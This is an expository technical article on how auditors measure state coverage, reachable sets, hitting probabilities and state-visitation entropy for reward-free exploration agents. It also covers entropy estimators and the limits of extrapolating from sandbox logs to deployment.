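# State coverage and reachable-set measurement for reward-free exploration agents

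## Reward-free exploration agents and the evidence an audit can collect

A reward-free exploration agent is a program that acts in an environment without a task. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. Normally the designer assigns a number, the reward, to what happens, and the program changes its behaviour to collect more of it. During reward-free exploration, the agent receives no task reward and usually tries to visit as many different situations as it can or to learn how the environment responds.

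Auditors who examine a reward-free exploration agent before release work mainly from a record of the states it visited in a test environment. They use this record to predict which states it will visit after release, in a different environment. This prediction requires a few definitions, which one small environment is enough to introduce.

### A corridor with 100 cells

For example, an agent might explore a winding corridor of 100 cells, numbered in order, with an entrance in front of cell 1. In each run, called an episode, the agent starts at the entrance and takes 100 steps. At each step, it chooses to move forward, move back or stay.

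The state describes everything about the environment at one moment that affects its future. In the corridor, the agent's position is enough. If the agent had a battery that could run down, the state would also have to include its charge. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for software that computes probabilities in models of this kind, uses the example of a children's board game in which the players pick fruit before a raven arrives. The state includes the fruit left on the trees, the raven's position and the latest throw of the dice. It leaves out the basket and the number of players, since neither affects who wins. An auditor also has to choose what to include, and a mistake is more serious because every later count will treat two situations with the same description as identical, even if one of them is dangerous.

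The transition probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Nearly all transition probabilities here are 0 or 1. For example, going forward from cell 12 always leads to cell 13. The exception is cell 99, which has a door in its wall. Going forward from cell 99 usually leads to cell 100, but one time in a million it takes the agent through the door into a hazard state, meaning a state in which serious or irreversible harm occurs.

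A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses actions from what it has observed, and a frozen policy no longer changes through learning. The agent in this example has a frozen policy of going forward at every step. It enters all 100 cells, one per step, in every episode except the one in a million that ends behind the door. No other policy gets through the door more often, because cell 99 is 99 steps from the entrance and even an agent that heads straight for it has only one step left to try the door.

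Freezing the policy lets an auditor run many episodes and treat them as repeats of the same process. If the fixed policy depends only on the current state, the agent and environment together form a Markov chain, a process in which the current state alone determines the probabilities of the next one. While the agent is still learning, there is no single chain to measure because the policy changes over the course of training.

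### Why anyone trains an agent without a task

The standard definition, from *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020), splits learning into two phases. The agent first runs a number of episodes without any reward and stores the states it saw and the actions it took. It then receives a reward function, possibly one chosen to be as difficult as possible, and must work out a near-optimal policy from the stored data alone. The fewer exploration episodes this takes, the better the agent explored. This setup is useful in practice because designers tend to write reward functions by trial and error, and collecting new data for every draft is wasteful.

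*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends the same procedure to organisations that plan to learn offline from a fixed dataset. An agent with a task learns about its environment as a by-product of pursuing reward, but an agent without one has to explore widely on purpose, because nobody knows yet which states will matter.

Sparse rewards are another reason. A robot that is rewarded only for opening a particular drawer learns nothing until it happens to open it, so its behavior before the first success matters a lot. Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, therefore train a policy to visit a wide range of states and use it as the starting point for later tasks. Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, liken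 this preparation to the unsupervised pretraining that has worked well elsewhere in machine learning.

The latest version of the argument concerns world models, learned simulators that let an agent predict what its actions will do. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) argues that the value of exploration depends on how useful the resulting world model is for later tasks, and that state coverage is only a useful proxy. It sorts the objectives that replace the missing reward into three families. Curiosity objectives reward prediction error, uncertainty or learning progress. Entropy objectives reward visits to thinly sampled regions, and competency objectives reward behaviour whose outcomes an observer can reliably tell apart. An auditor should find out which family an agent belongs to, since only the entropy family aims directly at visiting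 everything. An agent rewarded for prediction error gains little from the corridor once it can predict it, so there is no particular reason to expect it to keep sweeping the cells.

The exploration phase can produce a dataset, a world model or a policy, and a good result for one does not imply a good result for the others. Pratticò and colleagues warn that a method may discover many states during training yet end with a policy that stays in a small region. In that case, an audit that quotes the training record describes earlier versions of the agent rather than the final policy.

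### Where the agent went, could go and will go

People discussing reward-free exploration agents can easily confuse where an agent went, where it could go, and where it will go, but different measurements bear on each question.

An audit can measure where the agent went by counting visits. In a recorded episode of $T$ steps, the visit frequency of a state is the number of steps that ended there, divided by $T$. Coverage is the fraction of a stated list of states, or groups of states, visited at least once, while visitation entropy measures how evenly the visits are spread. Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026) point out in *SUN* that the two measures can diverge. For example, an agent that sweeps the corridor once and then spends the next 999 episodes in cell 1 has full coverage of the cells but very uneven visits.

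These are facts about the episodes on record. To say something about the policy, the auditor needs the visitation distribution, the share of time the policy is expected to spend in each state:

$$d^{\pi}(s) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Pr(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $s_t$ the state after step $t$. Mutti and colleagues treat the state frequencies in one episode as a single random draw whose expected value is this distribution. In the corridor, cells 1 to 99 each have a share of exactly 0.01, cell 100 has slightly less, and the hazard state has 0.00000001. In almost every episode, the frequencies are 0.01 for every cell and zero for the hazard state.

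Papers also use other versions of the distribution. The stationary version is the long-run limit for an agent that is never reset. The discounted version gives step $t$ a weight proportional to $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so later steps count for less. Pratticò and colleagues explain it as the chance that the agent is in a given place when it stops after a random number of steps with mean $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the mean is 99 steps, and the hundredth step of an episode has about 37% of the weight of the first. A hazard that takes many steps to reach therefore gets less weight under discounting than under a plain average, so an auditor comparing figures from two papers has to check which version each used.

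The reachable set is the set of states an agent could enter from the starting states within a time limit. It can be defined for one policy, as the states that policy enters with a probability above zero, or for any policy, as the states that at least one policy could enter. Suppose a second agent always turns round at cell 50. Its own reachable set ends there, while the set for any policy still includes all 100 cells and the hazard state.

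Engineers who verify control systems work with both the set of states reachable under any policy and the set reachable under one specific policy. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) describes general reachability analysis as covering every admissible control input and every disturbance, but its own methods deal with systems controlled by one specific neural network. If the agent will keep learning after release, the set for any policy is the safer one to request because it still holds when the policy changes, although it also includes states this agent would never reach. Recorded episodes can show that a state is in the set but not that a state is outside it, which is why the paper says that sampling scales well but gives no formal guarantee.

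The definition of "reachable" also needs checking in each paper. Yang and colleagues call a state reachable if some policy gets there in bounded expected time. The hazard state doesn't meet this definition within a single episode, because an agent that misses its one chance never arrives. If time is counted across episodes, the state is reachable, with an expected wait of about 100 million steps.

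A reachable set has nothing to say about likelihood. Cell 1 and the hazard state are both members, though the agent enters one of them every time and the other once in a million episodes. Where the agent will go is a question about the hitting probability, the probability that a policy enters a given state or set of states $B$ within an episode:

$$p^{\pi}(B) = \Pr(s_t \in B \text{ for some } t \le T \mid \pi)$$

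*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines this quantity for one policy over a limited number of steps, and defines its minimum and maximum over all policies. For the hazard state, the minimum is 0, which an agent achieves by staying at the entrance. The maximum is one in a million, which the sweeping agent reaches.

Hitting probability and share of time are easy to confuse. An agent that enters a state at all spends at least one step there and at most $T$ steps, so for any single state:

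$$d^{\pi}(s) \le p^{\pi}(s) \le T\,d^{\pi}(s)$$

In a 100-step episode, the chance that the agent enters a state at least once (the hitting probability) can be up to 100 times the share of time it spends there. The hazard state reaches this limit because the agent gets there only on the last step. For irreversible harm, the hitting probability is the relevant measure, because one step in the state is enough to cause the harm.

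### From a recording to a claim

All the figures so far come from a sandbox, an isolated environment in which auditors run and record an agent before deployment, but an audit has to support claims about what happens after deployment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which covers the companies that build the most capable AI systems, defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based examination by a qualified party, meant to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that standards are being met. It proposes graded assurance levels so that readers can see which assumptions they must accept to trust the result. Audit evidence for exploration agents should likewise include both a measurement and the assumptions that link it to a claim, because the measurement alone supports very little.

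Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, distinguish measurements, evaluations and claims. A measurement assigns a value to some property of a system, an evaluation interprets that value in context, and a claim asserts something based on it. For the corridor, "the agent entered all 100 cells in each of 1,000 recorded episodes" is a measurement. "The agent explores the sandbox thoroughly" is an evaluation. "The agent will not enter a hazard state after release" is a claim that goes far beyond that measurement. The wider the gap between the measurement and the claim, the more justification Salaudeen and colleagues ask for.

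For that last claim, the auditor must assume at least that the state description distinguishes the hazard from the harmless cells, that 1,000 episodes are enough to judge by, that the deployed policy is the frozen one from the test, and that actions have the same effects outside the test environment as inside it. If any of these assumptions fails, the claim can be invalid even though the measurement is accurate. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) finds the same pattern in AI systems already in use, where people treat data collected for one purpose as evidence for a different claim.

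Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, shows that two well-supported findings may not together support a further conclusion. Suppose the auditor establishes that the agent entered every cell on the list, and an engineer establishes that every cell on the list is safe. It doesn't follow that the agent will stay somewhere safe, because neither has shown that the list contains every state the agent can enter.

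Safety-critical industries justify a system with a structured argument called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes the standard definition, which ties the argument's conclusion to "a given application in a given operating environment". The corridor example shows why the conclusion is limited in this way. The agent could be moved, with its policy unchanged, from the sandbox to a building that has the same corridor, cells and door, where the only difference is that the door now opens in one episode in ten.

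| Quantity | Sandbox | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Cells entered when the door stays shut | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| The agent's hitting probability for the hazard state | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Highest hitting probability under any policy | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Share of time in the hazard state | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

A record of 1,000 sandbox episodes has about a 99.9% chance of containing no entry into the hazard state. Reynolds compares this to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far fits the hypothesis that emeralds are green, but also the hypothesis that they are "grue", meaning green if first examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. The clean record likewise fits a door that never opens, a door that opens once in a million episodes everywhere, and a door that opens once in a million episodes in the sandbox but once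 in ten outside. Enough sandbox episodes could eventually rule out the door that never opens, but no number could distinguish the other two, which differ only outside the sandbox. To distinguish them, Reynolds points to other kinds of evidence, such as samples from the target setting, deliberate changes to the features that might matter, and background knowledge of why they would matter. An auditor of the corridor would want records of the door from real buildings, or at least an account of what keeps it shut in the sandbox.

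## What state-visitation entropy measures and how it is estimated

Visitation entropy condenses an agent's visitation distribution into one number for how evenly it spreads its time. For a distribution $d$ over $S$ states, the formula is

$$H(d) = -\sum_{s} d(s)\,\log d(s)$$

and a state with a share of zero adds nothing to the sum. Natural logarithms give the result in nats and logarithms to base 2 give it in bits, with one nat equal to about 1.44 bits. An agent that never leaves one state has an entropy of 0. The maximum is $\log S$, which an agent reaches only by dividing its time equally among all $S$ states. For the 100 cells of the corridor, the maximum is 4.605 nats.

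Entropy is easier to interpret when converted into a number of states. An agent with an entropy of $H$ nats spreads its time as widely as one that divides it equally among $e^H$ states. *StateCraft* (2026), which trains a video world model, reports 5,615 distinct states in its training corpus and an entropy of 6.70 bits for the pooled visits. This is equivalent to an even spread over only about 104 states ($2^{6.70}$), whereas an even spread over all 5,615 would give 12.46 bits.

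Some papers rescale the entropy. *Learning Complementary Routes for Scouting Persimmon Orchards during Shoot Growth with CoverShare* (2026) divides it by the logarithm of the number of valid states, so that environments of different sizes share a scale from 0 to 1. The *StateCraft* corpus would score 0.54 on this scale, which makes its coverage look much higher than 104 states out of 5,615 does. An agent may also be unable to reach a score of 1. In the pendulum experiments in *SUN*, the agent's entropy fell because a pendulum has to swing repeatedly through the same slow positions to build up momentum.

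### One policy, several entropies

The visitation distribution can be an average over an episode, a discounted average or a long-run limit, and each version has its own entropy. The differences can be very large. One example is the corridor agent that always moves forward, if we ignore the door and assume that the end wall holds the agent in cell 100 in a run without resets.

| Version | Averages over | Entropy of the forward agent |
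|---|---|---|
| Finite-horizon | The 100 steps of an episode | 4.605 nats |
| Discounted, $\gamma = 0.99$ | An endless run, with early steps counting most | 3.53 nats |
| Stationary | The long-run limit of an endless run | 0 |
| Sum of per-step entropies | Nothing: each of the 100 steps has its own entropy | 0 |

*Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues, 2023) introduces the per-step sum, which it also calls visitation entropy. This version adds up the entropies of the distributions of the agent's state and action at step 1, step 2 and so on. The forward agent is always in cell 40 at step 40, so every term is zero even though the agent visits the whole corridor. An agent scores high on this version only if its position at each step is hard to predict.

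Authors disagree about which version suits exploration. Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni (2026) argue against discounting in *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* because it gives the agent an artificial horizon of roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, while an explorer should also visit more distant states. They use the stationary version instead. Their theory requires that the agent can get from any state to any other, and in their grid worlds the cells that would trap it send it back to the start. An environment with irreversible harm does not meet that requirement. The finite-horizon version is the natural choice for auditing fixed-length episodes, and "state-visitation entropy" below refers to that version unless the text names another.

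### How the objective developed

Visitation entropy began as an objective to maximise. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018) proposed that an agent without any reward should learn a policy whose discounted state-visitation distribution is as uniform as possible. The paper's algorithm builds up a collection of policies. In each round, it estimates how often the current collection visits each state and assigns a temporary reward that is highest in rarely visited states. A planner then finds a policy to maximise this reward, and the algorithm adds that policy to the collection with a small weight.

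This procedure provably gets as close as desired to the maximum, given a good enough planner and good enough estimates of the visits. The result is a mixture that draws one policy at the start of each run and follows it to the end. An auditor who records only a few runs may therefore miss some of the policies.

Later theoretical work reduced the number of episodes the search needs. Tiapkin and colleagues recast it as a game in which a forecaster predicts where the agent will go and the agent earns more for visiting states the forecaster considered unlikely. They calculate that, as the tolerated error $\varepsilon$ becomes small, the number of episodes grows as $1/\varepsilon^6$ for the original algorithm and $1/\varepsilon^2$ for their best version. Halving the error therefore multiplies the episodes by 64 for the original algorithm and by 4 for their best version.

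A method by Adamczyk and colleagues (2026) computes the best policy directly from the environment's transition probabilities, without running the agent, though so far they have tested it only in deterministic grid worlds with known transitions. *K-Myriad* (2026) maximises the entropy of the pooled visits of many policies running in parallel. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) applies the idea to language-model agents and penalises them for observations that repeat within an episode.

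Whether entropy is worth maximising is less settled. *CIG* (2026) compares exploration methods on MiniGrid, a set of small grid puzzles. Its proposed method had lower per-episode entropy than two of the other methods on every task, but the highest success rate on five of the six. The method rewards the agent for reducing uncertainty about how the environment works, which mattered more in these tests than visiting a wide range of states.

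*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives a more extreme case with three states. One opening action would reveal an unknown fact about the environment, but every policy that maximises discounted visitation entropy instead moves to a random state that reveals nothing and stays there. The visits are well spread when averaged over many runs, although the agent hardly moves within any single run.

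### What a high value implies about a particular state

State-visitation entropy depends only on the shares of time an agent spends in different states, not on which state each share belongs to, so swapping the labels of any two states leaves it unchanged. Suppose a building has two wings of 50 rooms each. One agent divides its time evenly among the rooms in the left wing, and another does the same in the right wing. Both have an entropy of $\log 50$, or 3.91 nats, although they have no room in common. If the right wing contains a hazard, we can't tell from the entropies which agent will meet it.

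Only a value close to the maximum constrains where an agent has been. Let $k = \log S - H(d)$ be the shortfall from the maximum. This shortfall equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the visitation distribution and the uniform one, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Pinsker's inequality then limits the difference for any set of states $B$:

$$\left|\, d(B) - \frac{|B|}{S} \,\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{k}{2}}$$

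The share of time an agent spends in a set of states $B$ is within $\sqrt{k/2}$ of $B$'s share of all states, where $k$ is the entropy shortfall in nats. This bound is informative for large sets. For example, with a shortfall of 0.01 nats, an agent spends between 43% and 57% of its time in any given half of the states.

State-visitation entropy is close to useless for detecting that an agent avoids a small set of states. An agent that avoids a fraction $\beta$ of the states and spreads its time evenly over the rest falls short of the maximum entropy by only $-\log(1-\beta)$, which is 0.01005 nats when it avoids 1% of the states. Solving for $\beta$ gives the largest fraction of the states that an agent can avoid completely at a given shortfall.

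| Shortfall from $\log S$ | Pinsker margin | Largest fraction of states never visited |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 nats | 0.7 percentage points | 0.01% |
| 0.01 nats | 7.1 percentage points | 1% |
| 0.1 nats | 22 percentage points | 9.5% |
| 0.5 nats | 50 percentage points | 39% |

To rule out that the agent never visits one of a million listed states, an auditor would need to show that the entropy is within about 0.000001 nats of its maximum. Even maximum entropy doesn't determine a state's hitting probability, the chance that an episode visits it at least once. In a 100-step episode, that probability can be anywhere from 1 to 100 times the share of time the agent spends in the state.

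State-visitation entropy counts a hazard like any other state, so an agent that comes to harm more often can score higher. Adding the corridor's hazard state to the list makes 101 states, with a maximum entropy of 4.615 nats. The hazard's share of visits, 0.00000001, contributes about $1.8 \times 10^{-7}$ nats, while cell 100's contribution falls slightly, so the entropy rises from 4.605 by about $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$ nats. In the building where the door opens in one episode in ten, the same calculation gives 4.608 nats, which is slightly higher even though the agent comes to harm a hundred thousand times as often.

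Other formulas give rare states more weight. Hazan and colleagues mention the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution, which averages $\log(1/d(s))$ over all the states on the list, and suggest that minimising it may encourage even coverage more strongly. For the sandbox corridor it is 4.742 nats, compared with a best possible value of 4.615, so the neglected hazard state is easy to detect. But the cross-entropy is infinite if any state on the list has no visits.

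Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Exploration by Maximizing Rényi Entropy for Reward-Free RL Framework*, start from a practical question: how many independent draws from the visitation distribution does it take, on average, to see everything at least once? That number shoots up as any one share approaches zero, whereas the Shannon entropy may hardly move. They recommend the Rényi entropy instead:

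$$H_\alpha(d) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\log \sum_s d(s)^\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this becomes the Shannon entropy. At $\alpha = 0$, it is the logarithm of the number of states that could be visited, so evenness no longer matters. The hazard state adds about 0.00002 nats at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.003 nats at $\alpha = 0.1$. These are improvements, but they assume the auditor knows the hazard state's share. If the state never appears in a log, its estimated share is zero, and so is its contribution for every positive $\alpha$.

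Zhang and colleagues also argue for measuring pairs of states and actions. In their example of five states in a row, one action moves the agent to the next state and the other returns it to the first. The policy with the highest state entropy never tries some actions in some states. Similarly, the forward agent in the corridor enters every cell but never moves back, and its visitation entropy contains no information about what moving back would do.

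### The average over episodes and the single episode

In 2022, Mutti and colleagues pointed out a mismatch between the usual objective, which averages the visits over infinitely many episodes and then takes the entropy, and practical algorithms, which compute the entropy of a finite batch. They proposed taking the entropy of each episode first and then averaging. Because entropy is concave, the average of the episode entropies can never exceed the entropy of the averaged visits, and it can be much lower.

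Their illustration is an agent that starts between two rooms, with just enough steps to tour both and pass through the middle in between. Suppose its policy depends only on its current position. The best it can do for the usual objective is to flip a coin in the middle, tour the chosen room, return and flip again. With independent flips, a quarter of the episodes cover the left room twice, a quarter cover the right room twice, and half cover each room once. (The paper calls these three outcomes equally likely, which independent flips do not give.)

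If we ignore the middle position, visits pooled over all episodes are even, so their entropy is $\log S$. An episode that covers one room twice has an entropy of $\log(S/2)$, 0.69 nats lower. This happens half the time, so the average episode entropy is about 0.35 nats below the maximum. An audit report that gives only the pooled entropy would make this agent look like a perfect explorer, even though it misses a room in half its episodes.

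An agent that remembers which room it has toured avoids the problem by choosing the other one. Mutti and colleagues proved that a policy with memory can always reach the highest possible episode entropy without randomness, while policies that look only at the current state generally fall short. They checked this in two environments with three states each. In the first, a simplified version of the two rooms with nine steps, the policy with memory followed an ideal route every time, while the best policy without memory often did not. But finding the best policy with memory is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. An auditor also has to include the agent's memory in the state description, because the agent's position alone no longer determines what it will do next.

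Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst (2026), in *Maximum-Entropy Exploration with Future State-Action Visitation Measures*, found the same trade-off in training. They reward an agent at each step for the variety of what it will visit from then on. Their agents covered more within single episodes but had slightly less variety across episodes.

Pooling over several agents hides even more than pooling over episodes. If 50 robots each stay in their own room, the fleet has an entropy of $\log 50$, but each robot has an entropy of 0. *Learning Complementary Routes for Scouting Persimmon Orchards during Shoot Growth with CoverShare* computes such a team score for its scouting robots and acknowledges that the score cannot show which policy contributed the new coverage. Anyone who plans to release one robot from a fleet needs the entropy of that robot.

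### Estimating entropy from counts

All the values so far assume a known visitation distribution. An auditor usually has a log of $N$ visits instead, in which state $s$ appears $n_s$ times. The plug-in estimate puts the observed frequencies into the formula:

$$\hat{H} = -\sum_s \frac{n_s}{N}\,\log\frac{n_s}{N}$$

This estimate is too low on average, because chance makes some states look more frequent than they are and others less, and unevenness lowers the entropy. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) proves this and shows that for $K$ possible states and a large number $N$ of independent samples, the average error is about $-(K-1)/(2N)$. With 100 equally likely states and 1,000 samples, the estimate falls about 0.05 nats short. An agent that completely avoids 1% of the states can fall only about 0.01 nats short of the maximum entropy, so an estimate from a log of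 this size is too imprecise to show whether the agent avoided them.

The Miller–Madow correction adds the missing amount back to the entropy estimate. Since the true number of states is often unknown, the version in *Entropy estimators for Markovian sequences* (2023) uses the number of distinct states logged, which leaves unseen states out of the correction. The error formula also treats visits as independent, but an agent's consecutive states rarely are.

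Neither method works well when the log has not many more samples than there are states. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (2014) cites a result by Liam Paninski that if the number of samples grows only in proportion to the number of states, the worst-case error of both estimates does not shrink to zero. According to *Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation* (2014), the best estimators need on the order of $S/\log S$ samples for $S$ states. For a million states that is roughly 72,000, up to a constant factor.

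Entropy can be estimated from relatively few samples because it does not depend on which state is which. An estimator can work from how many states appeared once, how many appeared twice, and so on. It can therefore estimate entropy well from a log in which most of an environment's million states never appear, so an accurate estimate does not show that the log covers the environment.

*The Harmonic Entropy Estimator* (2025) describes an estimator whose bias is exactly a weighted sum of expected missing masses, the total probabilities of the states missing from samples of various sizes. The error in the entropy estimate therefore depends on how much probability remains unseen, which the auditor has to estimate separately.

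### Estimating entropy from distances

Most robots have positions, angles and speeds that vary continuously. Such a robot practically never returns to exactly the same state, so every count is 1 and the plug-in estimate is $\log N$ whatever the robot does. The auditor can divide the space into cells and count those, or work with the distances between recorded states. The second approach estimates the differential entropy, which replaces the shares with a probability density $f$ and the sum with an integral:

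$$H(f) = -\int f(x)\,\log f(x)\,dx$$

The usual method for estimating state-visitation entropy goes back to L. F. Kozachenko and N. N. Leonenko in 1987. Where an agent spends a lot of time, its recorded states lie close together, so the distance from a state to its nearest neighbour indicates the density there. *On the Kozachenko-Leonenko Entropy Estimator* (Delattre and Fournier, 2016) explains why this works.

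1. For each of $N+1$ recorded states in $d$ dimensions, find the distance $R_i$ to the nearest other recorded state.
2. Compute the volume of a ball with that radius, $v_d R_i^d$, where $v_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. In two dimensions this is the area $\pi R_i^2$.
3. Estimate the density at the state. The ball reaches just far enough to touch one of the $N$ other states, so the density is about $1/(N v_d R_i^d)$.
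4. Average the negative logarithms of these densities and add a correction:

$$\hat{H} = \frac{1}{N+1}\sum_{i=1}^{N+1} \log\left(N\,v_d\,R_i^d\right) + 0.577$$

The correction is needed because the distance to a single nearest neighbour gives a noisy estimate of the density. For a large log, the true density multiplied by $N v_d R_i^d$ behaves like an exponential random variable with mean 1, whose logarithm averages $-0.577$ rather than 0. Many papers instead use the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour, which reduces the noise and needs a different correction.

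The result has no natural zero and can be negative. Recording a robot's floor position in centimetres instead of metres multiplies every distance by 100 and raises the entropy by $2 \log 100$, or 9.2 nats, even though the robot's behaviour is the same. Two figures are therefore comparable only if they use the same variables in the same units. *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) handles this carefully. It pools 50,500 visited states for each training run and standardises them with one mean and one standard deviation, taken from a pool to which every method contributes equally. By this measure, its new training method did not consistently improve the spread of states.

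The more serious difficulty is the number of dimensions. The method assumes that the density is nearly constant inside each ball, but when there are many dimensions, even the nearest neighbour is far away. Delattre and Fournier show that for smooth densities the bias shrinks no faster than roughly $N^{-2/d}$. Halving the bias therefore takes $2^{d/2}$ times as much data: twice as much in 2 dimensions, about 11 times in 7 and about 1,000 times in 20.

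Random error is less sensitive to dimension than bias is. *Analysis of k-Nearest Neighbor Distances with Application to Entropy Estimation* (2016) derives bounds under which the variance falls in proportion to $1/N$ in any dimension. From about four dimensions up, bias is usually the larger part of the error, but repeating the measurement reveals only the random part. Repeated estimates can therefore agree closely and still be far from the true value.

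One partial remedy, from *Efficient multivariate entropy estimation via k-nearest neighbour distances* (2016), is to combine estimates for different values of $k$, with weights chosen so that the main errors cancel. This works in any dimension if the density is smooth enough. Another is to extrapolate from samples of different sizes, as Delattre and Fournier do, but they doubt this is sensible in practice unless the log is very large, because in seven dimensions it makes the variance term about 109 times larger. According to *Entropy Estimation via Uniformization* (2023), the problem is unavoidable without strong smoothness assumptions.

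Lombardi and Pant (2015) note in *A non-parametric k-nearest neighbour entropy estimator* that the classical method also does badly when variables nearly determine one another or have very different spreads. Robot data often meets both conditions, since joints move together and positions are measured in metres but angles in radians.

### MEPOL and the choice of features

MEPOL, an algorithm introduced by Mutti, Pratissoli and Restelli in *Task-Agnostic Exploration via Policy Gradient of a Non-Parametric State Entropy Estimate*, popularised the distance method in reinforcement learning. It trains a single neural-network policy to maximise the entropy of its finite-horizon visitation distribution. In each round, the agent runs a batch of episodes, and the algorithm estimates the entropy from the distance between each visited state and its $k$-th nearest neighbour, usually with $k = 4$. It can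 estimate the entropy under a slightly different policy by reweighting the same states. It then updates the policy in small steps that raise the estimated entropy, and collects a new batch once the policy has moved too far from the one that produced the data.

The methods were also compared on a neutral measure, the entropy computed from counts after dividing two dimensions of each environment into cells. Each method was run eight times. MaxEnt in the table is a practical version of the algorithm by Hazan and colleagues.

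| Environment | MEPOL | MaxEnt | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar, a car in a valley | 4.31 | 3.36 | 1.98 |
| Ant, a four-legged robot | 3.67 | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Humanoid, a two-legged robot | 1.92 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

If these values are in nats, the Ant trained with MEPOL spread its time as widely as if it had spent equal time in each of 39 cells, compared with 6 for a random policy. The MaxEnt values are lower than those Hazan and colleagues published, partly because Hazan and colleagues counted all states visited during training, whereas Mutti and colleagues measured one batch per method. An audit of a frozen policy also needs a batch from that policy alone.

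A standard learning algorithm that started from the learned policies also solved tasks with rare rewards, such as getting the Humanoid to stand up, that were extremely hard to learn from scratch.

The length of training episodes affected which states the agents visited. In a grid world with four rooms, a policy trained for 200 steps spread out quickly but did poorly in longer runs because it had specialised in places that were easy to reach. The Humanoid, which moved on ground without obstacles, did well in longer runs. An entropy measured over one episode length therefore need not hold for another, and a released agent may run for much longer than its test episodes.

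MEPOL also assumes that the agent keeps returning to all parts of the environment under every policy, which the paper says excludes "unsafe behaviors or dangerous states". This assumption is common in the field and mathematically convenient, but it means that the objective does not account for states from which the agent cannot return.

State-visitation entropy also depends on which features count as the state. The full description of the Ant has 29 dimensions, but Mutti and colleagues maximised the entropy of only 7, the position and orientation of its body. For the Humanoid, they used 24 of 47. They chose these features to get reliable, interpretable behaviour, and also ran the algorithm in a 200-dimensional grid world to show that it could handle more. For an auditor, success there is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a training signal only has to rank policies correctly, while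 an audit figure has to be accurate in itself. In 200 dimensions, halving the bias takes $2^{100}$ times as much data.

An agent can spread its visits evenly over the chosen features and still cover few values of the features left out. Suppose the corridor agent has a battery with 10 levels of charge, which makes 1,000 states. If it visits every cell equally often but always with a full battery, the entropy of its position is at the maximum of 4.605 nats. The entropy of position and charge together is also 4.605 nats, but the maximum for that is 6.908. The agent has never been in 90% of the states, so its behavior on a low battery is unknown. An auditor should therefore check which variables an entropy figure includes before interpreting its value.

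### Other measures of spread

In *How do Offline Measures for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning behave?*, Hollenstein, Auddy and colleagues (2020) tested several alternatives to entropy for summarising a log of continuous states. They used artificial data where the right answer was clear, generating points in a 25-dimensional box from four kinds of distribution and varying how widely the points were spread.

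One measure divides the box into equal bins and counts the share that contain a point. The rule for choosing the bins is meant to give five points per bin, but in 25 dimensions even two divisions along each axis make 33.5 million bins, so almost any log leaves nearly all of them empty. Another measure averages the side lengths of the smallest box around the data. A few extreme points are enough to stretch this box, so the measure soon reaches its maximum and stays there. A third adds up the variances along all the axes. In a test with two clusters of points placed far apart, the box and variance measures both gave high scores despite the large empty region between the clusters.

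One proposed measure of exploration is the divergence between the data and a uniform distribution, taken in both directions. It was estimated in two ways, from the distances to nearest neighbours and from the ratio of data points to uniformly drawn points in each neighbourhood. To imitate an agent that overshoots and slides along the walls, points were generated beyond the limits of the box and moved back to its edge. Only the ratio method correctly showed a decline in exploration. With the two separate clusters, the distance method appeared to do better. Both methods used the same data and definition, so their results differed only because of the estimator. An exploration score is therefore hard to interpret if the report doesn't name the estimator.

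### When the log contains observations

Logs often contain what the sensors recorded, which may differ from the true state. A camera can show two different rooms as the same image, and a noisy position sensor can report movement while the robot stands still. Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues (2024), in *The Limits of Pure Exploration in POMDPs*, studied what the entropy of observations reveals about the entropy of states in this situation. (A POMDP is an environment that the agent observes only partially.) In general the two can differ by as much as the logarithm of the number of states or observations, whichever is larger. Knowledge of the sensors narrows this down:

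$$H(\text{states}) \ge H(\text{observations}) - H(\text{observations} \mid \text{states})$$

The last term is the sensor's noise, meaning the average entropy of its readings when the true state is fixed. Suppose a sensor in the corridor is equally likely to report the correct cell or either of its two neighbours. Its noise is $\log 3$, or 1.10 nats. If the readings have an entropy of 4.6 nats, the entropy of the agent's true positions is at least 3.5 nats. If the readings have an entropy of 1.10 nats, the agent may not have moved at all. An auditor can use this bound because the noise can be found in the sensor's specifications or measured in a separate test.

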